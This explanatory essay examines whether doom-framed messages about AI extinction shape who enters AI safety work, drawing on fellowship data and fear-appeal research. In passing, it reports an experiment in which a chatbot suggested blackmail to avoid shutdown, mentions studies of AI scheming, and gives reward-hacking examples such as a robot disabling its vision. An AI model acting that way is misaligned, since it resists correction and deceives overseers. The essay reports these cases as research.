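# Whether Alarming Messages About AI Affect Who Enters AI Safety Work

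## How people hear about AI danger and enter AI safety work

AI safety work is paid or funded work meant to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may do. Some of it is policy advice or campaigning, but the argument about recruitment mostly concerns technical researchers. They test how AI models behave, try to find out what goes on inside them, and look for training methods that make a model reliably do what its developers intended. This last problem is usually called alignment. The researchers work in AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, universities, nonprofits and a few government institutes.

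Some people entered AI safety work because someone told them that AI could kill everyone. Most such warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Critics worry that the warnings attract anxious, ideological or hurried people and put off curious technical ones. Others reply that the warnings are true, or that gentler messages bring in people who then work on the wrong problems.

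### Two ways to present the field

A doom-framed message leads with the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, usually soon. One example is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which its British publisher advertises with the phrase "global suicide bomb". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, starts conversations in bars and airports with the line "I think we might all die".

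A technical framing presents AI safety as a set of open research problems about how AI systems behave and how to make them reliable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is an early example. It covers accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrates five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might knock over a vase because doing so is quicker (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask a person about every object on the floor, so it has to learn from a few answers to throw away sweet wrappers but keep phones (scalable oversight). It should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an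 office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

A technically minded reader can start on these problems straight away. In the vase example, the designer could subtract reward for a broken vase, but cannot list everything else that the robot might break. The designer could instead subtract reward for any change, in proportion to the distance *d*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s*<sub>0</sub>) between the present state of the room and its state at the start. But the robot would then have a reason to prevent all change, including changes that people make. Another option is to compare the room with how it would have been had the robot done nothing. That requires a definition of "doing nothing", and a robot holding a heavy box could cause harm by suddenly going limp. Amodei and colleagues left the problem open.

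"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately illustrates accidents with everyday examples, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase, instead of extreme scenarios. It argues that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to have a useful discussion of accidents, and that such scenarios tend to produce imprecise speculation. But someone who fears extinction can still recruit with everyday examples, so the choice reveals little about how much danger a speaker sees. Dario Amodei, whose name comes first on the paper, is now chief executive of Anthropic, where some senior safety researchers speak openly of extinction.

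Many messages mix the two. Safety groups pay for videos that show how fast AI is improving, or a present-day system doing something unexpected, and The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that these videos do not always include the most dire forecasts. The definitions above classify a message by what it leads with.

### The landmark warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on alignment long before most of the field existed. In April 2022 he published a post known in the field as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that survival was out of reach, so the aim should be to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, log<sub>2</sub>(*p*/(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability of surviving, so a project that raises *p* from 1% to 2% adds about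 one bit of dignity.

The post appeared as an April Fool's piece and confused many readers. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the title and final answer were jokes and that Yudkowsky believed the rest. Views within MIRI varied more than the post might suggest, since five of its researchers, surveyed about a year earlier, had put the chance of a bad outcome anywhere from 66% to 98%. Yudkowsky also advised readers against wailing about doom in the streets, because he thought it would link a true belief with people who cannot control their emotions.

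Two years later, MIRI (2024) announced in its April newsletter that broad communication and policy change were now its top priority, ahead of technical research, because it had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025 and reached the New York Times best-seller list. The book calls for a halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025) described it as intended for everyone, not just policymakers and technical people.

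The most widely seen warning came a year later, from someone outside this circle. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years researching pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for the last four months, at Anthropic (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He was therefore more a model builder than a safety researcher, and he said he was leaving the industry.

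Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He did not call the companies' safety work fake. In Stanciuc's account of his argument, the work is inadequate given the pressure around it, and researchers who see the hazard carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but worried that pressure to race would force a company to cut corners. He had left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, and offered this as evidence that he was not promoting the company. He still held equity in OpenAI.

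Coxon's resignation differed from an ordinary one because colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) reported that a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Critics answered that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits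 them. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to dismiss the insiders, but conceded that outsiders cannot check warnings this vague.

Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though this is probably the number of views, and one person can view a post several times. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mostly to timing, since the American public had turned against AI data centres in the months before, and pointed out that a warning can spread this way whether or not it is true.

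A newcomer is likely to have heard these messages before seeing an advertisement for a training programme, although none of them was a job advertisement. Yudkowsky's post was for people already worried about AI, the book was for the general public, and Coxon was leaving.

### From first contact to a job

People may first hear about AI danger through a book, a video, an online course or a university student group. Organisations then try to keep them involved. For one book, MIRI published discussion questions and offered to support reading groups, possibly with free copies.

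Of the ways people hear about AI danger, video has grown fastest recently. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously, which built a pipeline of people into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government. By April 2026, safety groups were also paying popular video makers, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supported experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they made in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. Wording also made a large difference to views. Drew Spartz,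 who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and it flopped. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", a detail from deeper in the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

Those who take a next step usually enter a fellowship, a funded training or research placement that is a main way into the field. Many fellowships last nine to twelve weeks, and others last three to five months. MATS, one of the best documented, pairs fellows with established researchers and has recently admitted only about one applicant in twenty. About three quarters of its fellows now stay on for an extension of six to twelve months. In 2024, fellows had to win an outside grant before they could extend.

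The next step after a fellowship is a grant for independent research, a doctorate, a job, or another fellowship. MATS followed up one group of 18 people five months after their extension. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. That sample is tiny, but in a larger dataset of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, and 11.1% did one afterwards. About 80% of MATS alumni remain in AI safety, which can mean a permanent post or a series of temporary ones. Employers are part of the reason. In interviews that MATS held in late 2025, hiring managers and funders described organisations that hire only senior people who need almost no supervision. It is therefore easier to enter the field than to settle in it, and that insecurity may itself change people.

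### How many people this involves

Nobody has a proper count of the people working in AI safety. A 2025 estimate put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, but it covered only organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours thinks this leaves out perhaps a few thousand people. 80,000 Hours has collected data on AI careers since 2024 but seems not to have published totals that separate stable jobs from fellowships, grants and job-hunting.

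People who run fellowship programmes project 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, plus about 300 in other kinds of work. These are places offered over a year, whereas the 1,100 figure counts people working in the field at one time. Many places are also part-time, and some people take two, so the field is not tripling every year. If every research place were full-time and lasted three months, they would add up to 500 to 625 years of work. That is still a large intake for such a small field, and whatever shapes the intake could change the field's make-up within a few years.

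### What a message could change

Suppose a fellowship runs two advertisements, one with a doom framing and one with a technical framing. The applicant pool for each is everyone who applies after seeing it. The admissions filter is the set of tests, interviews and mentor choices that then decide which applicants get a place. A marginal entrant is someone who enters under one message but would not have entered under the other. A student who would have applied after seeing either advertisement is not marginal, no matter how she felt about them.

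A selection effect is a difference in who enters the field. An effect of the work is a change that the job, its insecurity or its community causes in people after they enter. The two can look identical from outside. For example, a researcher who sleeps badly in his second year may have been anxious when he arrived, or he may have become anxious while waiting to hear about his third grant.

The two advertisements might attract entrants who differ in several ways. Neuroticism is a tendency toward worry and other negative emotions, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Intrinsic motivation means doing work because it is interesting in itself, as with the puzzle of the vase. Mission motivation means doing it for the good it may do or the harm it may prevent, and one person can have both. People also differ in their timelines, which are their estimates of how many years remain before AI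 far exceeds human ability. Someone who expects three years has little reason to begin a five-year doctorate. Efficacy is the belief that a recommended action works and that one is able to take it. A reader can finish a doom-framed book convinced of the danger but without this belief.

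## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

### Where the claim comes from

Some of the sharpest criticism of using fear to recruit people comes from inside the field, much of it on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post their work. In November 2022, seven months after Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", a student who was dropping out of Stanford to work on alignment posted *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* on the forum. The student had taken the subject seriously for about a year, believed little time remained, and described crying at night over what humanity was about to lose.

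That sounds like someone whom alarm had recruited. But the student attributed the burnout people reported to a community that "constantly hints that you might just not be good enough". The student was responding to an argument that they read as telling researchers below a certain level of ability to leave alignment. A commenter under the post came closer to a claim about recruitment. The commenter was less worried about people who lacked skill but loved the work, since they might improve, than about people with neither skill nor enthusiasm, whom "vague existential angst" had pushed into careers that did not suit them.

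Valentine, who used to teach workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit close to the field, has argued since 2022 that worry about AI can work like an addiction because it distracts people from an older pain. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), he wrote that the community's approach for about two decades had been "to frighten people into action". This usually meant giving money or frightening more people, and sometimes finding or becoming a promising alignment researcher. He thought this approach made sense in a burning house, where everyone has to get out at once, but that in a house sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves people exhausted and scared without stopping the sinking.

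Valentine also guessed at the source of the alarm. He suggested that many very clever people may carry a pain from infancy that they cannot put into words, and express it by convincing one another that the world is doomed. He was not sure that this was true, and admitted that it would be hard to disprove. In his account distressed people produce the alarm, whereas the recruitment critics say that alarm brings in distressed people. Both could happen at once and reinforce each other, but evidence for one would not establish the other.

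Testing the claim requires comparing two messages, which neither writer does. A test could show a doom-framed message to half of a large group of similar people and a technical framing to the other half. The prediction is that those who enter AI safety work after the doom-framed message will be more anxious, more ideological or more hurried than those who enter after the technical framing.

### Anxious, ideological or hurried

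The "or" joins separate claims. Someone can be calm and patient but refuse to consider opposing arguments, and constant worry doesn't necessarily prevent a person from finishing a doctorate.

The obvious way to measure anxiety is with a neuroticism questionnaire. People should fill it in before they see either message, because answers about mood given just afterwards would partly reflect fright at the message. The claim would be supported if people who enter after the doom-framed message score higher than those who enter after the other one, and equal scores would count against it. We can learn very little from the Stanford student's tears, because we do not know how anxious the student was before hearing about AI.

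"Ideological" is harder to define. A more useful meaning than believing that AI will probably kill everyone is that a person's beliefs respond too little to evidence. The first meaning makes the claim true but trivial, since people who act on a warning mostly believe it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* cites researchers who warn that people already worried about AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour in studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. To test for this, one could show every entrant the same ambiguous record of a model's behaviour, followed by equally strong new evidence that it was either harmless or sinister. An ideological entrant who was already worried would change their mind a lot after the sinister evidence and hardly at all after the evidence of harmlessness. An entrant who did the reverse because they were committed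 to the view that AI is safe would be just as ideological.

Shared convictions in the field are limited evidence about whom its messages attract, because people can adopt those convictions after they join. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge and maintains itself partly through web forums and career advice. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads books such as *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She picks up most of her convictions along the way. A field of people like her would look ideological even if the first message she heard had attracted an ordinary mix of students.

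A hurried entrant has short timelines and acts on them, such as by leaving a degree, applying within weeks of first hearing about the problem, or taking only projects that finish in a few months. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. That haste is sensible if the forecast is right, so a study that records haste also needs a second measurement, such as whether entrants would make the same choice again a year later.

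Haste is harmful if the skill takes a long time to learn. A commenter on the student's post had heard from researchers that one to two years is a realistic period over which to judge someone's research. The commenter also cited the alignment researcher John Wentworth's estimate that people have about five years' worth of bad ideas to get through before the possibly good ones. The commenter acknowledged that these are impressions, but an entrant who expects the world to end in three years is unlikely to plan for five years of learning.

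### Selection, the work and a common cause

Suppose a survey found that AI safety researchers sleep worse than other programmers. There would be at least three possible explanations, though critics of alarming messages about AI might take the finding as proof of their view.

People who sleep badly may be more likely to respond to the message and enter, which would be a selection effect. Or people may have slept well until they joined, which would make their poor sleep an effect of the work. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* proposes an effect of the second kind, and a commenter gave an example. In 2015, after the commenter had studied mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months, a senior member of the community told them they were probably not clever enough for alignment. Two years later, the senior member admitted to having been wrong.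 The remark would have hurt just as much if a paper with no alarming message had brought the commenter in.

One person who replied to Valentine had worked about as hard as possible since 2015. They attributed their occasional depression and burnout mostly to their local working environment and their own psychological mistakes, and very little to timelines. This is a single self-report, so it carries limited weight, but it also concerns what happens to people after they enter the field.

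Ideology can also grow after people enter the field. Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, wrote in *The psychology of AI doom* that he had seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention or praise, and become more alarmist over time. He wrote that they then felt obliged to stay consistent with what they had said before. Ng criticizes what he regards as hype about science-fiction dangers, and he granted that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. If he is right about the pattern, a survey of experienced researchers would overstate how alarmed they were when they applied.

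The remaining explanation is a common cause. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has a reason to work on the problem and a reason to lie awake, whatever message they heard. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 computer science students believe the danger is great. Of these, 30% enter AI safety work and 50% sleep badly. Of the other 900, 1% enter and 10% sleep badly. Within each group, bad sleepers are no more likely to enter than good sleepers. The field gains 30 + 9 = 39 people, and about 16 of them (41%) sleep badly, compared with 14% of all the students.

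Nobody in this example entered the field because of a tendency to sleep badly, and nobody has worked in it long enough for the job to disrupt their sleep, even though the field appears to attract insomniacs. The example also includes no recruitment message. If a fellowship replaced its doom-framed advertisement with a technical one, the same worried students would still apply, unless the change also stopped them from believing in the danger.

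A message can create the belief itself, which complicates the claim. A reader who had never thought about extinction might finish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply for a fellowship and start sleeping badly. The book would then have caused both the application and the poor sleep, even though the reader had previously been no more anxious than anyone else. This harm is real, though it may fade, and it is different from attracting people with an anxious temperament.

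To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to randomly assign the messages so that people who already believe in the danger are about equally common in both groups. Researchers would also need to measure people before they see the message, when they apply, and after some time in the job.

### Counting applicants and entrants

Even a clear selection effect does not show that a message is bad. The following example is also invented, and its numbers only illustrate how the parts fit together.

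Suppose a fellowship sends a doom-framed message to 10,000 people and a technical message to another 10,000, and each group includes 2,000 anxious people. The technical message persuades 1% of the anxious people and 1% of the rest to apply, which gives 20 anxious applicants and 80 others. The doom-framed message persuades 3% of the anxious people and 1% of the rest, which gives 60 anxious applicants and 80 others. Anxious people then make up 20% of the applicants who received the technical message and 43% of those who received the doom-framed one.

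Suppose that the admissions process then accepts 5% of anxious applicants and 10% of the others. Nine people enter after the technical framing, one of them anxious, and eleven enter after the doom-framed message, three of them anxious. The anxious share rises from 11% to 27%, but eight calm people enter in both cases. The doom-framed message has added two anxious entrants without crowding out any calm ones, though someone who saw only the percentages might conclude otherwise.

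The arithmetic is easier to see as a ratio. The number of anxious entrants for each other entrant is

(2,000 / 8,000) × (3% / 1%) × (5% / 10%) = 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375,

or three for every eight. The fractions stand for the audience, the message and the filter. With the technical framing, the middle fraction is 1 instead of 3 and the answer is one for every eight. The filter in this example is twice as hard on anxious applicants, and the doom-framed message still triples the ratio. Tougher admissions therefore do not remove the difference between the messages, as long as the filter treats the two applicant pools alike.

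Suppose next that the doom-framed message also puts off some calm people, so that only 0.6% of them apply. That makes 48 applicants, of whom about five get in. Compared with the technical framing, the fellowship gains two anxious entrants but loses about three calm ones, so it has fewer entrants overall. In this example, the total falls if the application rate among calm people drops below 0.75%, meaning that alarm drives away more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have applied.

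The table adds two cases in which the fellowship has exactly nine places. Fractions of a person are averages over many such campaigns.

| Invented case | Anxious applicants | Other applicants | Anxious entrants | Other entrants | Anxious share of entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical framing | 20 | 80 | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Doom-framed, repels nobody | 60 | 80 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Doom-framed, repels some others | 60 | 48 | 3 | 4.8 | 38% |
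| Doom-framed, repels nobody, nine places | 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 27% |
| Doom-framed, repels some others, nine places | 60 | 48 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 38% |

A fixed number of places is probably closer to how a single round of a fellowship works. According to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme now turns most applicants away. With nine places, the extra anxious applicants do displace others, and the number of calm entrants falls from 8 to about 6.5 even though the message put nobody off. If the message also puts people off, the number falls to about 5.5. That last drop is smaller than it would be without a limit, because the fellowship admits people it would otherwise have rejected.

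The percentage of anxious people in the field is a poor guide to how alarming messages affect who enters it. Suppose a doom-framed message attracted no extra anxious people but drove away two thirds of the others. About 20 anxious people and 27 others would apply, and the fellowship would admit one anxious person and 2.7 others. The anxious share of those admitted would be 27%, the same as in the case where the message drove nobody away.

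A survey that found the field calmer than the public would not settle the question either. If the doom-framed message drew 1.5% of anxious people instead of 3%, and repelled nobody, about 16% of its entrants would be anxious. That is less than the 20% in the audience, because the filter removes so many anxious applicants, but more than the 11% among entrants who saw the technical framing.

### Ability, and the people who never apply

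The lower admission rate for anxious applicants was an assumption, and it may be wrong, since anxious people are not necessarily less able. Interviewers might also mark down nervous candidates whose work is as good as anyone's, and so reject good researchers. If both groups had a 10% chance of admission, the doom-framed message in the simplest case would bring in 14 people instead of 10, and the extra four would have passed the same tests as everyone else.

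The same applies to displacement. If an anxious applicant takes the last of nine places, they presumably did better on the selection tests than the person who came tenth. The field loses only if the tests miss a quality that anxiety weakens, such as the ability to keep working for years without results. It might also gain if the tenth applicant's main strength was being pleasant in interviews.

So the result depends heavily on how many capable people the alarm repels, and there is some reason to think it repels some. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had long regarded the field with the suspicion they would have of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". But academics had other complaints, including unsupported claims on LessWrong, so it is hard to know how much of the suspicion was about doom. Saphra also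 said that safety research had become a very popular topic in universities. Some of the people whom alarm puts off may study the same questions in a university department without calling it AI safety work, in which case the fellowship loses an applicant without any drop in the number of researchers working on the problem.

A fellowship's own records cannot settle whether alarming messages affect who enters AI safety work, because they cover only people who applied. The records could include anxious applicants' questionnaire scores and test results, but they would omit a curious programmer who closed the page after reading the first line about extinction.

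## Predicting what a frightening message will do

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people respond to fear appeals, which are messages that use fear to get people to follow a recommendation. Most of their experiments concerned health, including smoking, cancer and HIV, and tests of messages about AI are a separate literature. But the older research suggests why one programmer might act on a warning about extinction while another closes the page.

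### Acting on the danger or on the fear

The extended parallel process model is the most frequently used theory of frightening messages, according to Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*. Witte (1992) proposed it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why these messages work in some studies and fail in others.

According to the model, a reader first judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems small or remote, the reader ignores the message. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988 two US government agencies advised 80 million households to test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

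A reader who feels threatened then judges whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message gives no information about either, people rely on past experience and what they already believe.

As long as efficacy seems greater than the threat, people try to control the danger, for example by buying sunscreen if they are worried about skin cancer. If the threat seems greater, they try to control their fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the risk or deciding that the message is manipulative. Witte calls this switching point the critical point. In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear. If nothing raises efficacy along with the threat, making a message more frightening can therefore help up to a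 point and then make things worse.

Nuclear accidents and radioactive waste are probably the hazards most like AI among those Witte discusses, since people dread them and feel unable to do much about them. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened.

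Witte counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear. That seems doubtful, because protests sometimes get reactors closed. Witte's model suits dangers that people can avoid by themselves, such as sunburn, better than dangers that only governments or companies can remove. A reader who responds to a warning about AI by joining a protest may not be avoiding the problem.

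### The average effect

The largest review of fear appeals, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 127 papers containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with an effect size of *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

The statistic *d* is the difference between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another:

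*d* = (average with the frightening message − average without it) / standard deviation

An effect of 0.29 is fairly small. If one picked a person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be the more persuaded of the two about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message did nothing. Put another way, if 10 people in 100 would have taken some action anyway, about 16 would take it after an effect of this size. (Both conversions assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

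A fellowship cannot use this figure to estimate how much better a doom-framed message would do than a technical one. When a study allowed more than one comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the most frightening message with no message, and a good technical advertisement would also do better than no message. The results varied between samples much more than chance would explain. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt, so some of the persuasion may have come from anger or disgust.

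More fear did not clearly help, either. In 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did about as well as the moderate one (*d* = −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24). The interval is wide enough that a modest gain or loss is still possible, but the result does not support a recruiter's assumption that warning of extinction will persuade people better than warning of a milder danger.

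### How much depends on efficacy

Tannenbaum and colleagues also checked which features went with larger effects. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. The averages happened to be the same when they compared messages recommending one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), with those recommending repeated ones, such as regular exercise (0.21). If 10 people in 100 would have acted anyway, an effect of 0.43 would raise that to roughly 20, and an effect of 0.21 to roughly 14.

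These comparisons are between different studies, so they do not prove that the efficacy statement or the one-time action caused the difference. Messages about vaccination differ from messages about exercise in many other ways.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, even without an efficacy statement. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had been less encouraging. They accepted only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, so that each combination of high and low had its own group. Just six studies qualified. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed it only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). The three researchers advised against using threats unless a pilot study had shown that the programme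 raised efficacy. One of them later argued on Sciencer (2016) that earlier reviews had been too lax about which studies they included.

Six studies can easily miss a weak effect. But the two reviews may conflict less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, not by whether the audience felt able to act. Some of the messages without efficacy statements probably worked because their audiences already knew what to do, as drivers watching a film about car crashes already know how to fasten a seat belt. Peters and colleagues, by contrast, asked about people whose efficacy was low.

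An average effect can also hide cases where a frightening message backfired. Tannenbaum and colleagues included an experiment by Smalec and Klingle on persuading people with bulimia to seek help. The effect was 1.40 when a frightening message came with the reassurance "It'll be easy, don't worry", but −0.60 when the message warned that seeking help would be hard. The negative figure means that people responded less well than the comparison group. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the sizes mean little, but the pattern fits Witte's model. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Allen, also found that defensive reactions were greatest when strong fear came with low efficacy.

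*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), a later review, examined the two parts of efficacy separately. It covered 158 comparisons and 19,736 people, and found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. It is only partly independent of the earlier review, because Albarracín worked on both and about nine tenths of the comparisons came from the earlier collection. Messages that included a statement that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not mention whether it works. Telling people they could take the action made no clear difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without).

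Self-efficacy may still matter, because only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used varied self-efficacy information by itself. They also looked at 19 comparisons in which experimenters had varied the efficacy information in a frightening message. Adding favourable information had an effect of 0.79 compared with leaving it out or casting doubt on the action, more than twice the average effect of the fear appeals themselves.

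Newer research has mostly measured attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes towards vaccination and intentions to get vaccinated. In the only study that measured behaviour, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got the vaccine. Fear appeals do not always change beliefs as intended either. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

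### Adding something the reader can do

The message "We will probably all die because of AI" describes an extremely severe threat that includes the reader. But it includes no recommended action, so readers have to supply their own sense of efficacy. A machine learning engineer might think of several experiments to try, while an equally worried accountant might have no idea where to begin and decide that the threat is hype.

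If so, a bare warning would favour people who already believe they can contribute, which might include both capable engineers and people who badly overrate themselves. Witte's model gives at least as much reason to expect doom-framed messages to select for confidence as for anxiety, the trait critics say they select for. Nobody seems to have tested this.

A second message could begin with the same sentence and then add a task: "This small model has learned to cheat at a game. Spend Saturday finding out how, then send us what you found." Many programmers would see that they could do this, so the task supplies self-efficacy. It does much less for response efficacy, which is the part that mattered in Bigsby and Albarracín's review, because it doesn't show readers that the exercise makes anyone safer.

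A doctor can cite trials showing that a vaccine prevents tetanus, but nobody can honestly promise that another alignment researcher will prevent extinction. Evan Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The more hopeless a warning sounds, the less reason a reader has to think that research will work. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" changes the goal to adding a little dignity, which someone can still achieve while thinking that humanity will almost certainly die. It is unclear whether this goal would motivate a newcomer.

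A recruiter could make a smaller claim, for example that the Saturday exercise will show readers whether they enjoy this kind of work. That claim is believable and useful, but the exercise would only help readers learn about a career. It would not reduce the danger described in the message's first sentence.

Two other findings suggest that frightening messages about AI may have a smaller effect than the average from health research. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, fear appeals about the environment had an effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. One possible reason is that having a mole checked protects the person who does it, while one person saving electricity barely affects the climate. The environmental figure comes from 11 comparisons, though, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger but very uncertain effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics.

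The share of women in the audience may also matter. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, the samples averaged 66% female, and the effect was about 0.03 larger for every additional ten percentage points of women. If that trend held elsewhere, an audience that was only 20% female would show an effect of about 0.15, half the overall average. This is again a comparison between studies, so the trend may reflect other differences between them.

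### From signing up to staying

The research on fear appeals is most likely to carry over to one-time actions, such as applying for a fellowship. Tannenbaum and colleagues included signing up for stress management training among their examples of such actions, and this is not very different from signing up for a course on AI safety.

Researchers have to keep reading papers, fixing code and starting again after failed experiments for years after a frightening message has faded. If the difference between one-time and repeated actions holds here, alarm will increase applications more than it increases the number of people still doing research five years later. A programme that judged its advertisements by the number of applications would then overrate the frightening ones.

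We can't tell from the experiments how large that difference would be. Tannenbaum and colleagues' longest category of delay was more than 14 days, and only 27 samples fell into it. In PsyPost's *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015), Albarracín advised against relying on fear alone and said that training people in the skills they need would probably work better in most contexts. Introductory courses and fellowships provide this kind of training, so a frightening advertisement may only need to persuade someone to join one.

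These studies measured whether people changed their minds or behaviour, but none measured who joined an occupation. An average effect of 0.29 could mean that everyone became slightly more willing to act, or that a few people changed a great deal while the rest stayed the same. A claim about selection effects depends on which people changed, and the average doesn't show that.

Research offers little evidence on that question. Tannenbaum and colleagues listed personality among the audience characteristics that had received relatively little attention. Their collection includes one experiment, by Wheatley and Oshikawa in 1970, that separated people by anxiety. A frightening advertisement improved attitudes among less anxious people (*d* = 0.30) and slightly worsened them among more anxious people (*d* = −0.14). Critics of doom-framed messages would have expected the opposite. But each comparison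 included fewer than 50 people, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

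## Checking whom each kind of message persuades

Only a few studies have tested how people respond to messages about the dangers of AI. In most, participants reported what they believed or which text they preferred. Some also recorded how much participants already knew, which makes it possible to compare how newcomers and experts react.

### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spent about 13 minutes summarising the case that advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

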